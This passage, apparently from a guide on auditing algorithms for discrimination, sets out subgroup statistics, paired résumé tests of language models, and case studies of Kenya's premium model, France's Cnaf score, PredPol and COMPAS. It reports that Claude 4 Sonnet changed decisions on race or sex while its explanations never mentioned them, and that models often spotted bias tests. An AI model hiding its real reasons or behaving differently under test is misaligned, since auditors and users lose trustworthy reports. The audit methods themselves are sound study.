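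Bommasani and colleagues had enough data to break race down by sex. The pooled selection rates for Black women (53.0%) and Black men (52.0%) were almost the same. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against Black men. For Black applicants as a single group, the figure was 25.9%.

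The lower impact ratio for Black women may partly reflect how the applicants were divided. Each group's selection rate is now measured against the highest rate among many smaller groups, such as white men or Asian women. That rate is usually higher than the highest among a few larger groups, which lowers everyone else's impact ratio. The figures also leave out applicants who did not report their sex. An auditor can find out whether Black women fared worse than Black men at a particular position by comparing the two groups directly.

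Combining two sexes, five races and four age bands already makes 40 groups, and testing them all raises the same problem of false alarms as testing hundreds of positions. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for such searches. It compares each group's rate with the overall rate, tests whether the difference exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false alarms. Each test calculates how much the records would have to be reweighted to make the disparity fit the hypothesis. More reweighting means stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

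Applied to the COMPAS data, the method identified Black men under 25 as a group with an unusually high rate of predicted reoffending, while white women had a lower rate than average. Age probably explains part of the first result. ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for other factors. To isolate the role of race, an auditor should also compare young Black men with young white men.

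An auditor can use the same method to issue a "certificate of fairness" when it finds no statistically significant disparity. That name is risky because a small group will often pass simply for lack of data. It is safer to decide how large a disparity would matter and certify a group only if its whole confidence interval lies below that level. The 40 older women would not pass this test for any reasonable limit, and the auditor would have to report that there are too few records to tell whether they face a disparity that large. Combining several years of records might provide enough data, as long as the vendor did not change the software during that time.

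## Testing the system with constructed cases

Records of past decisions can show that one group fared worse, but real people differ in many ways at once, so the records seldom show which difference the system reacted to. An auditor who can submit constructed cases can change one detail at a time. In a paired test, the two cases differ only in a sign of group membership, so a consistent difference in results must come from that sign.

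### From housing visits to software

According to Head and Metaxa's *AI Auditing*, activists began testing housing providers in the 1940s by visiting them to see whether people of colour got equal treatment. Balakrishnan's *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2022) explains that communities organised many of these early tests themselves, with researchers in a supporting role. This was slow work, and researchers later turned to correspondence studies, in which they send applications from invented people.

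In the best-known correspondence study, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) put the study's gap at about 3.2 percentage points, with a callback rate of 6.5% for Black-sounding names. Résumés with Black-sounding names therefore received a third fewer callbacks, although summaries of the study sometimes claim they received half as many.

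The method used to test employers' decisions also works on software. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney reported that Google searches for Black-sounding names were 25% more likely to bring up adverts suggesting an arrest record. Researchers now use four main designs.

| Design | What the auditor does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct queries | Submits cases to the system and records the outputs | Résumé tests of language models | The version tested may not be the one in use |
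| Fake accounts | Creates invented users who differ in one trait | Booking requests to Airbnb hosts, who accepted guests with Black-sounding names 16% less often | Invented users have little history |
| Scraping | Collects results that a site displays | Recruiters' search results on résumé sites, with a slight penalty for female names | The people listed differ in more than one trait |
| Recruited users | Asks real users to share what they see or earn | The Shipt Calculator | Volunteers may differ from other users |

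Only direct queries and fake accounts allow a true paired test. With scraped or donated data, the auditor has to adjust for other differences statistically.

### Running a paired test

Suppose an auditor can submit résumés to a hiring program that returns "interview" or "reject", and she wants to know whether signs of race affect the result.

The auditor first chooses names to signal group membership. A single pair is not enough, because the program might react to something peculiar to one of the names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex. The auditor should also check that people associate each name with the intended group.

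The two résumés differ only in the name, with the same schools, employers and dates. A gap between their scores doesn't show whether the program penalised one group or favoured the other, so it helps to add a third version with no name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model rated an underqualified résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name.

#### How many pairs

Pairs in which both résumés get the same answer reveal nothing about the direction of a gap. The sample size therefore depends on how often the answers differ:

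pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × share of pairs with different answers ÷ gap²

The constant, (1.96 + 0.842)², gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level if the gap is real.

The auditor can use a pilot or earlier work to estimate the share of pairs that get different answers. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the share was 5.8%. At that rate, the auditor would need 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.02², or about 1,140 pairs, to detect a gap of 2 percentage points. Detecting a gap of 1 point would take four times as many, about 4,550.

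Pairing lets the auditor send far fewer résumés. If the program accepted half of all applicants and she sent unrelated résumés rather than pairs, she would need about 9,800 for each group to detect the same 2-point gap.

She may need more pairs if their results are not independent. If she sends four pairs to each job advert and their results have a correlation of 0.1, she needs 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3 times as many pairs, or about 1,480. Resubmitting the same pair adds little if the program gives it the same answer every time, so the extra pairs should use new résumés and names.

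#### Randomising and analysing

The auditor should assign names to résumés at random and shuffle the order of submission, in case the vendor updates the program partway through. If the program ranks several candidates together, she should also vary their positions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that language models moved the first-listed candidate up by 0.11 places on average, which was about as large as the largest effect they measured for race.

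They also describe a mistake in one of their own side tests. Black-named candidates seemed to score 0.32 points lower under reworded instructions, but their applications in that subset were weaker. When the researchers compared identical applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

For the analysis, let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named résumé succeeded and c the number in which only the Black-named one did. McNemar's test calculates:

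χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so χ² is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. Gao and colleagues sent four pairs to each job posting, so they also calculated a confidence interval that allows for this grouping, from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

If the test finds no disparity, the auditor needs to know whether it could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting artificial disparities in their data. Their analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 places at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08. The interval for the smaller gap included zero, so the analysis could not reliably detect gaps that small.

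### Gender Shades and later face tests

Some signals are hard to change while everything else stays the same. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested whether programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph work equally well for all skin types. Two standard collections of test photographs were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned, so a program could do badly on darker-skinned people and still score well overall. They built a collection balanced by sex and skin type and ran it through three commercial programs. Error rates reached 34% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

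This test was constructed but not paired, because the groups consisted of different people in different photographs. It tested how well the systems guessed a person's sex, although people often cite it as a test of face recognition, which matches a face to an identity. According to Head and Metaxa, a follow-up found improvement only in the services of companies the researchers had contacted. The 2018 error rates therefore don't describe current products.

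Later tests of face recognition itself also found disparities. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white faces. The size of the difference varied widely between algorithms, so a buyer needs results for the particular algorithm on offer.

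Test results also depend on the system's settings. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition and got several false matches with police mugshots. The ACLU used the default confidence threshold of 80%, while Amazon recommended 99%. Balakrishnan notes that police probably use the default, which makes it the more informative setting to test.

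### Who sees a job or housing advert

The advertiser chooses a target audience for an online advert, and the platform then decides which members of that audience see it. Facebook barred advertisers from targeting housing and job adverts by race or sex, but Head and Metaxa cite a 2018 study that found advertisers could still do so indirectly, for example by uploading a list of people or asking for an audience similar to an existing one.

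Researchers isolate the platform's part in who sees an advert by buying two adverts at the same time with the same budget and target audience. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues did this on Facebook with adverts for a range of real job types. The audience was up to 90% male for lumber jobs and up to 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs. Their housing adverts also reached audiences with different racial mixes. The targeting was identical, so it could not explain these gaps.

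The platform could still argue that the jobs required different qualifications or attracted different people. In 2021, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann controlled for qualifications by pairing jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces had different gender balances. One pair of adverts sought delivery drivers for Domino's, where most drivers were men, and Instacart, where most were women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advert than for the Instacart advert. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, so a platform can apparently deliver adverts without it.

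These experiments show that the disparity arises in the platform's delivery, but not which part of the delivery causes it. The platform may have predicted who would click, or learned from the first people who did. The experiments also do not show how many people missed a job because they never saw the advert.

### Résumé tests of language models

Outsiders can rarely test commercial hiring software directly. Many researchers instead test language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, because vendors build hiring products on them. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three openly available models that convert a text into a list of numbers. The closer a résumé's numbers are to those of a job description, the higher the résumé ranks.

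"Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval" (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) added names to 554 résumés and used three language models to compare them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each model and occupation, the study took the top 10% of résumés and tested whether each group appeared equally often, which gave 27 tests. White names appeared significantly more often in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. White men's names appeared more often than Black men's in all 27.

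These percentages count tests, so they do not measure how large the gaps were. In a later article, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), the researchers write that résumés with Black men's names "were selected 0% of the time" compared with white men's. A reader could take this to mean that the models rejected every Black man, but the original result is that Black men's names were not favored over white men's in any test.

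The main result also depends on the choice of names. To reflect the relative size of the two populations, the experiment used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of online text as the Black men's names. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

The equal-frequency test is better for isolating a reaction to race. But if Black applicants have rarer names, a model that favours common names will put them at a disadvantage, which is disparate impact. The first test helps assess this effect only if its name frequencies resemble those among actual applicants. A ratio based on population size may not match them, because the frequency of each name also depends on how many different names a group uses.

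Later tests mostly used models that answer questions in words, with different results.

| Test | Models | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 | Similarity to a job description | Mostly favoured white names, but reversed when names were equally common |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 | Yes or no to an interview | The 2023 model favoured white names by 2.12 points; later ones showed no gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points |
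| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 | Ratings, yes or no, and rankings | None of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests |

Gao and colleagues suggest that later training to align the models with human preferences first reversed the old bias and then reduced it. Their data fit this explanation, but only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. The results are a stronger argument against relying on an old audit. Among OpenAI's models alone, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white names in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and the 2026 model had no significant gap.

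A simple test may also miss bias that appears in realistic use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate and found almost no gap in short, plain tests. When they added details an employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black or female candidates. In one model, Mistral Small, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

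Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the indication of the applicant's race or sex changed. None of its explanations mentioned race or sex, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have found no sign that either affected the decisions.

Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is more recent and comes from a plan they fixed in advance, but they used short prompts and only 12 basic profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage. The result is good evidence that names have no large effect on these five models' outputs in that setting. It does not show the same for a hiring product that adds a company description and its own instructions to one of these models. An auditor should use the deployer's actual prompt if she can get it.

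### Choosing the next query

Queries can be expensive, and vendors may limit them. In active auditing, the auditor uses the answers so far to choose the next case. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, called BAFA.

It measures whether a system ranks people less accurately in one group than in another. The measure of accuracy, AUC, is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The auditor needs a large pool of cases for which she already knows the right answer and each person's group. The method then works as follows:

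1. Query a small starting sample that includes both groups.
2. Train two small models that roughly reproduce all the scores received so far. Train one to make the gap between groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. Treat the two models' gaps as upper and lower bounds. If they are close enough together, stop and report the midpoint.
4. Otherwise, query the cases on which the two models disagree most, and return to step 2.

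Suppose after 100 queries the bounds are 0.10 and 0.02, so the estimate is 0.06, give or take 0.04. If one model scores a biography at 0.9 and the other scores it at 0.3, the real system's score will differ from at least one of theirs. Retraining on that score should bring the bounds closer together. Querying a case that both models score at 0.5 would probably change the bounds little.

Hartmann and colleagues compared this with stratified sampling, which draws cases at random from each group. They counted the queries each method needed to bring its average error over 20 runs below a chosen tolerance.

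| System tested | True gap in AUC | Tolerance | Active queries | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector with a planted bias | About 0.14 | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector with a planted bias | About 0.14 | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

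The saving is largest where the researchers planted a severe bias and wanted a precise answer. The last row is an easy test, since an auditor who guessed that there was no gap would already be within 0.05 of the truth. For GPT-4.1-mini, the method was less accurate than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries.

In a real audit, the auditor doesn't know the error and has to rely on the bounds to decide when to stop. The true gap lay within the bounds more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech detector, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which the small models imitated less well. The repeated training also needs a lot of computing power, which may cost a small organisation more than the queries it saves.

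An easier way to save queries is to draw cases at random and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested this on selection rates, which are closer to disparate impact than AUC is. The auditor had to decide whether the gap between men and women exceeded 5 percentage points, using at most 4,000 queries. When the true gap was 17.2 points, the auditor used 191 queries on average. When it was 9.2 points, the auditor used 2,349 on average, and a quarter of the runs ended without an answer. The stopping rule has no exact guarantee on its error rate, so an auditor should simulate it before relying on it.

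*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes an active method that estimates disparities without reconstructing the model. Vendors who worry that an auditor will copy their product may accept this method more readily.

### What constructed cases can miss

A name can suggest class, age or foreign origin as well as race, so a reaction to names is not necessarily a reaction to race. Using several kinds of signal helps, because the same confusion is less likely to affect all of them. Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, comparing two historically Black colleges with two mostly white ones, and again found gaps in favour of Black candidates, though colleges also suggest other things, such as prestige. A résumé without a name may not be neutral either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex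 Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine models in which the prose of anonymised résumés still revealed applicants' identity.

Invented cases may not resemble real applicants. An auditor can change only the name on a résumé, but, as Balakrishnan points out, race also affects where people live, study and work. Using real résumés with the names changed makes each case more realistic, but the auditor still has to choose a mix that resembles the people who apply.

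A system may also recognise that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave their models four candidates with identical applications and asked what the request was for, the models identified it as a test of bias 89% of the time and ranked all four equally. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so they may have ranked the candidates equally simply because the text was identical. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models identified it as a test unprompted only 2% of the time. Disguised cases are therefore more informative, though they require more careful analysis.

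The version that outsiders can test may differs from the one a deployer uses. Wilson and Caliskan argue that open models can approximate the behaviour of commercial products built on similar technology. That is a good reason to investigate a product, but it doesn't show what the product does, since the vendor may have added its own training, instructions and cut-off. A provider might also answer auditors differently from customers. Many systems, including most benefits software, accept no outside cases, and submitting invented ones through the normal channel can be illegal. The deployer or a regulator then has to run the test.

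Even a perfect paired test can miss disparate impact, because it detects only a reaction to the signal the auditor changed. Suppose the benefits office let the legal-aid clinic submit test cases, and its software ignored names but flagged 30% of people who had moved in the past year and 5% of everyone else. Test cases that differed only in name would get the same result, even if one group was flagged more often because its members moved more often.

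| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who moved | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Flagged among those who moved (30%) | 360 | 480 |
| Recipients who did not move | 800 | 6,400 |
| Flagged among those who did not move (5%) | 40 | 320 |
| Total flagged | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 800 of 8,000 (10%) |

If the clinic changed only the names, both cases in every pair would get the same result, and the vendor could truthfully report that the software passed. Yet the software would still flag minority recipients twice as often, because more of them had moved. The clinic should also submit pairs that differ only in address history, which would show a 25-point difference in the share flagged. To learn how much this harms the minority, the clinic would still need the office's records of who had moved.

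## Rebuilding a model that cannot be queried

An auditor who cannot submit test cases to a model can sometimes build a copy and test that instead. She can repeat the training herself if she has the training data and knows the type of model and its inputs. She can also train a surrogate model if she has the real system's outputs for a set of people, using facts about those people to predict the outputs.

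| | Reconstruction from the recipe | Surrogate fitted to outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Match the inputs to the data, train on most of the records, test on the rest | Train a simple model to predict the outputs, then measure agreement on records it has not seen |
| Check on fidelity | Any real outputs the auditor can find, or the accuracy the developer reported | Agreement with the original, overall and for each group |
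| Claim it supports | A model built this way would disadvantage this group | These inputs are enough to reproduce the outputs for people like these |
| Claim it does not support | The deployed system does exactly the same | The original uses these inputs |

### Kenya's health-insurance model

Kenya's Social Health Authority began using a model to set health-insurance premiums in October 2024. President Ruto said in November 2026 that 33.7 million people were registered, according to Africa Check's *Kenya* (2026). Workers in the informal sector, who make up more than 80% of the workforce, must pay 2.75% of their income. Few have payslips or tax records, so the model uses 43 variables, such as the roof material, the type of toilet and the sex of the household head, to predict what they can afford. Economists call this a proxy means test.

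The government published a formula in March 2024 but not its inputs. Reporters from Africa Uncensored, working with Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian, asked for the details in August 2025 and got no answer until they complained to the ombudsman, who ordered the authority to respond. In November the authority named the 43 variables and the household survey behind the model, and confirmed the formula. It withheld the weights, the numbers the model multiplies each variable by.

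The reporters could estimate the weights because they were able to get the survey, which covers 17,000 households and records what each one consumes. The model predicts the logarithm of consumption per person:

log(consumption per person) = w₀ + w₁ × (number of rooms) + w₂ × (owns a radio) + …

Lighthouse Reports describes the steps:

1. Match each variable to a survey question, calculating a few from several answers.
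2. Separate urban from rural households, because the authority uses different weights for each.
3. Fit the regression to 80% of the households in each set.
4. Predict consumption for the remaining 20% and compare it with the survey's figures.

The regression used ordinary least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. It normally has only one solution, so anyone who uses the same records and variables gets the same weights. Reconstructing a neural network would give a much less certain result, because training it twice on the same data can produce two different models.

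Measured by R-squared, the rebuilt model accounted for 66% of the variation in the outcome among urban households and 46% among rural ones. It overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and got it right for 16%. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the wealthiest.

The model also wrongly placed 39% of the poorest two-fifths of households in the richer three-fifths. Random guessing would have misplaced 60%, so the model contains some information about poverty. But some of its errors were large. One elderly couple in Murang'a County sometimes skip meals, yet their premium under the model would be more than 2.5 times the correct amount, partly because they have a covered toilet and a radio.

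#### Why the poorest pay too much

Two households can give identical answers to all 43 questions and still consume very different amounts, perhaps because one has just lost its harvest. The model has to predict the same consumption for both. Least squares puts that prediction near the average for households with those answers, which is too high for the poorer household and too low for the richer one. The poorest households in a survey include many whose circumstances are worse than their answers suggest, so the model tends to overestimate their consumption, an effect called regression toward the mean.

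R-squared determines how strong the effect is. In a least-squares fit, the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, and it follows that, as a straight-line approximation:

average predicted distance from the mean = R² × actual distance from the mean

Both distances are in logarithms. A household that consumes half the typical amount is 0.69 below the mean. In rural areas the model would on average place it only 0.46 × 0.69 = 0.32 below, which is 73% of typical consumption. Its premium would therefore be about 45% too high. In urban areas the overcharge would be about 27%. A rural household that consumes twice the typical amount would pay about 31% too little. Surveying more households would not remove this error, because the answers do not contain the missing information.

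Poverty is often not a protected characteristic, so overcharging the poor is not in itself disparate impact. The reporters therefore also compared groups of poor households. Those made up mostly of women were more likely to be misclassified as non-poor. Mostly female households were less often poor overall, and the model shifted its estimates for the poor ones towards that higher average. The same happened to poor households with electricity and to those whose head had finished secondary school.

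An auditor could easily miss this kind of disparity. The sex of the household head is one of the model's inputs, and least squares makes the errors for each category of an input average zero in the training data. An auditor who compared the average errors for male-headed and female-headed households would therefore find almost no difference, even if poor households headed by women were paying far too much.

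#### The consultants' report

The reporters also obtained a confidential report by IDinsight, a consultancy that the authority had hired to evaluate the model just before the launch. The report called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". According to The Elephant, which published the full investigation, the consultants also criticised the survey for including too few households from the poorest areas and for predating several economic shocks. The reporters could not have discovered these flaws from their replica, because they trained and tested it on the same survey. Its error rates for the poorest may therefore be too low.

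IDinsight proposed replacing the single regression with two steps. One model would sort households into low, middle and high income, and further models would place them in narrower bands. Fixed rules would then override some results, for example by moving every household with a retired head to the 5,000 to 10,000 shilling band. The consultants estimated that predictions for low-income households would improve by 7%, but did not guarantee that the model would improve overall.

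When the reporters rebuilt this version, it placed 47% of low-income households in the correct band, compared with 54% for the original regression. Both versions overestimated the income of nearly half of these households. The result casts doubt on the fix but does not refute the consultants' estimate, because the consultants had collected new survey data and the reporters tested the changes on the old survey.

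David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government preferred to assess rich households correctly, even if that meant overcharging poor ones. He reasoned that poor people would appeal, while rich people would never volunteer to pay more. Ordinary least squares does not favour either group in this way. If the authority adjusted its model to carry out this preference, the replica lacks that adjustment and probably understates the overcharging. Appeals may not correct the errors. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs onto the Poorest* (2026) describes a woman who struggled to pay while pregnant and whose appeal the system denied without giving a reason.

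#### How closely the replica matches the real system

The reporters had no official predictions to compare with their own, so they checked that their R-squared values were close to those in a working paper on a similar model, co-written by a researcher involved in the system's early development. Academics at three universities also reviewed the replication. The R-squared check is fairly weak, because two models can predict consumption equally well and still disagree about a particular household.

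A stronger check would be to ask registered people for their answers and premiums, run the answers through the replica, and compare its premiums with the real ones. With enough exact results, an auditor could calculate the real weights. A formula with 43 variables and a constant has 44 unknowns, so 44 urban households with sufficiently varied answers would be enough for the urban formula, and another 44 rural households for the rural one. In practice she would need more, because a variable like roof material has several categories and the authority may round premiums or apply a minimum.

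It is also unclear which version is running. IDinsight delivered code for its version before the launch, but a year later the authority described the original regression. Neither the authority nor Safaricom, the telecoms company also responsible for implementing the changes, has explained the discrepancy. The real inputs may also differ from survey answers, because applicants fill in their own forms and the authority says it tries to fill in some values from government databases.

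The reporters therefore have good evidence that the disclosed method overcharges poor households, and that the proposed fix would not have solved the problem. But they cannot tell how many people the authority has actually overcharged, or by how much.

### The French family-benefit score

In France, campaigners obtained the weights but had no data on the population. Every month Cnaf, the national family-benefits agency, calculates a risk score for more than 13 million households and uses the scores to help choose whom to check. *CAF*, a page by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, includes the source code of the versions used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018. With the source code, the group did not need to retrain anything, although Zaccour and colleagues describe the audit as a replication by a group that knew only the model's objective function.

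According to a text published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, each variable has a weight between −0.81 and +0.89, and the program adds the weights and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. If it uses the standard logistic conversion, the largest weight multiplies a household's odds by e^0.89, or about 2.4, which would raise a score of 0.50 to 0.71.

La Quadrature du Net scored invented profiles of typical recipients. Journalists also ran the code, and Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* reports that better-off people could almost never score high enough to be investigated. Small changes in behaviour could also matter, such as having emailed the agency one month ago instead of two. La Quadrature du Net traced part of the problem to the target variable. Cnaf had trained the model to predict overpayments, not fraud, and overpayments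 are common among people on minimum benefits because those benefits have complicated rules.

Invented profiles cannot show how many real people are in such circumstances. Cnaf had that information, and in October 2025 its statistics department compared the households with the top 5% of scores with all recipients in 2024. The study came to light in a lawsuit against the algorithm. According to *Mémoire en observations*, by the plaintiffs' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2026), families receiving an allowance for a disabled child were among the groups overrepresented among high scorers.

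Cnaf disputes that its own study is reliable. The lawyer replies that it covers every recipient, which rules out sampling error but not other objections. One is that high scores led to checks on only about 1.9% of households in 2021, so the top 5% includes many people who were not checked. An earlier brief, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en réplique*, partly answers this by pointing out that the study also covers people whose scores led to a check in 2024, and that most categories made up about the same share of this group as of the top 5%.

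The same brief cites Cnaf figures showing that 37% of people with scores between 0.9 and 1 had not been checked within a year of scoring. Local offices and inspectors also affect who is checked, so even an exact copy of the score would not reproduce the whole decision system.

In January 2026 Cnaf introduced a new model and published its code and weights. According to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the agency left out nationality, sex, address and online behaviour to limit discrimination. But Cnaf's 2025 study had also tested this model, and the plaintiffs say that the same groups were overrepresented among the high scores. If they are right, the disparity can arise without the omitted variables.

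### The PredPol simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had an algorithm and realistic data for *To predict and serve?* (2016), but no deployment to study. The developers of PredPol, the program that the Los Angeles police dropped in 2020, had published a crime-prediction algorithm. Lum and Isaac ran it on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and noted which parts of the city it would have selected for extra policing each day in 2011.

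Police records did not show where drug use actually occurred, so the researchers estimated it by combining a national survey on drug use with a synthetic population, a set of invented residents who match the census. Estimated drug use was about equal across races, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. The researchers then assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime by 20% in the selected areas, which made the algorithm target those areas even more.

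Lum and Isaac queried their own implementation of the published algorithm, although Zaccour and colleagues describe the study as an audit that queried the model. Oakland was not using PredPol, and the company said it did not use the product to predict drug crime. The simulation is good evidence that the algorithm can reproduce uneven policing when the records reflect it, but not of how any police force treated residents.

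### Fitting a surrogate to outputs

Suppose the legal-aid clinic has a record for each of the benefits office's 10,000 recipients, including whether the software flagged them, but no recipe. It could build a surrogate as follows:

1. Set aside some of the records, say 30%.
2. Use the rest to train a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree, to predict the software's flag. The target is the flag itself, not whether the person was entitled to the money.
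3. Apply the surrogate to the records set aside and count how often it agrees with the software. The share of matching results is its fidelity.
4. Repeat the count for flagged people alone and for each group.

The overall figure can be misleading. The software flags 12% of recipients, so a useless surrogate that flags nobody would still agree with it 88% of the time. A much better surrogate could still hide the entire disparity, as in this example, which uses all 10,000 records for simplicity:

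| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 800 of 8,000 (10%) |
| Flagged by the surrogate | 240 of 2,000 (12%) | 960 of 8,000 (12%) |

If this surrogate misses 160 of the flagged minority recipients and wrongly flags 160 majority recipients, it agrees with the software in 9,680 cases, or 96.8%. A vendor could publish it as a faithful explanation of the software and truthfully state that the surrogate treats both groups alike. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues call this practice "fairwashing" and show that someone can deliberately search for such surrogates (*Fairwashing*, 2019). The clinic should measure the disparity from the software's own flags and use a surrogate only to look for possible reasons for it.

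### Whether COMPAS depends on race

Researchers have tried to work out the COMPAS formula from the scores that ProPublica obtained. ProPublica found an effect of race using a regression that divided age into only three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45.

Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker (2020) challenged this treatment of age in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They plotted COMPAS scores against age and found that the lowest scores at each age formed a curve, not a straight line. They took this curve to be the age component of the formula, subtracted it from the scores, and trained models to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Race added little, so they concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race other than through age and criminal history.

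Suppose, for example, that scores fall by 0.1 points with each year of age between 25 and 45, and that the Black defendants in this age band are 31 on average and the white defendants 34. The Black defendants would score 0.3 points higher on average because they are younger. A regression that treats everyone from 25 to 45 as the same age would attribute this difference to race.

The reconstruction is a serious objection to ProPublica's adjusted figure, but it is only partial, because COMPAS draws on a long questionnaire and the researchers did not have most of the answers. In *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable surrogate model to the scores and concluded that ProPublica's data probably lacked important inputs. Zaccour and colleagues note that the missing inputs may have altered ProPublica's fairness measures. That seems unlikely for the basic comparison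 of error rates, which used the recorded scores. Missing inputs are a bigger problem for either side's explanation of the scores.

The dispute matters more for disparate treatment than for disparate impact. Even if COMPAS uses age and criminal history but not race, Black defendants in the data still received medium and high scores more often. In that case, criminal history could be one of the inputs that contribute to the disparity.

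### Same outputs, different workings

A surrogate may match a system almost perfectly for every group and still work differently. Suppose the benefits office's software flagged only the 1,200 people who had moved at least twice in the past year. People who move often miss their post, so 1,180 of them have a returned letter on file, as do 20 other recipients. A surrogate that flags everyone with a returned letter would agree with the software in 9,960 of 10,000 cases, or 99.6%.

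The clinic might then ask the vendor to ignore returned letters, which would change nothing because the software never used them. The surrogate could also stop matching the software. For example, if the post office began forwarding letters to new addresses, the surrogate would flag fewer people while the software kept flagging the same ones.

The 40 cases where the two rules disagree are the most useful evidence. If the clinic has everyone's address history, it can see that the software flagged the 20 people who had moved twice but had no returned letter, and did not flag the 20 who had a returned letter but had not moved twice. If the vendor has withheld the address history, the clinic cannot determine this way which rule the software uses, however many other records it has.

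The same problem affects the weights in a regression. If two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are nearly always equal, then 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ give nearly the same result, although 2x₁ ignores x₂ and 2x₂ ignores x₁. In Kenya, households with a fridge usually have electricity too. If the authority cleaned the survey data differently from the reporters, its model might give more weight to the fridge and less to electricity than theirs does, while setting almost the same premiums. So the reporters' finding that poor households pay too much is more reliable than their findings about which variables are responsible.

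Matching a system's accuracy is even weaker evidence of how it works than matching its scores. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) used only a person's age and number of previous convictions to predict new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Their model and COMPAS were often wrong about different people, so the model did not reproduce COMPAS's scores.

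An auditor should therefore use a surrogate only to support claims about what predicts the system's decisions. The clinic could write that returned letters are enough to predict almost all of the software's flags, but not that the software penalises people for returned letters. To establish that it does, the clinic would need the code or permission to run paired tests on returned letters.

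## Judging whether an audit can be trusted

Suppose the benefits office's vendor answers the legal-aid clinic's complaint with an audit report showing no disparity. The report may be right, but a harmful system can also pass an audit because the vendor misled the auditor or, even if everyone was honest, because the audit measured the wrong thing.

### How a harmful system can pass

| What happens | How it may show | Check |
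|---|---|---|
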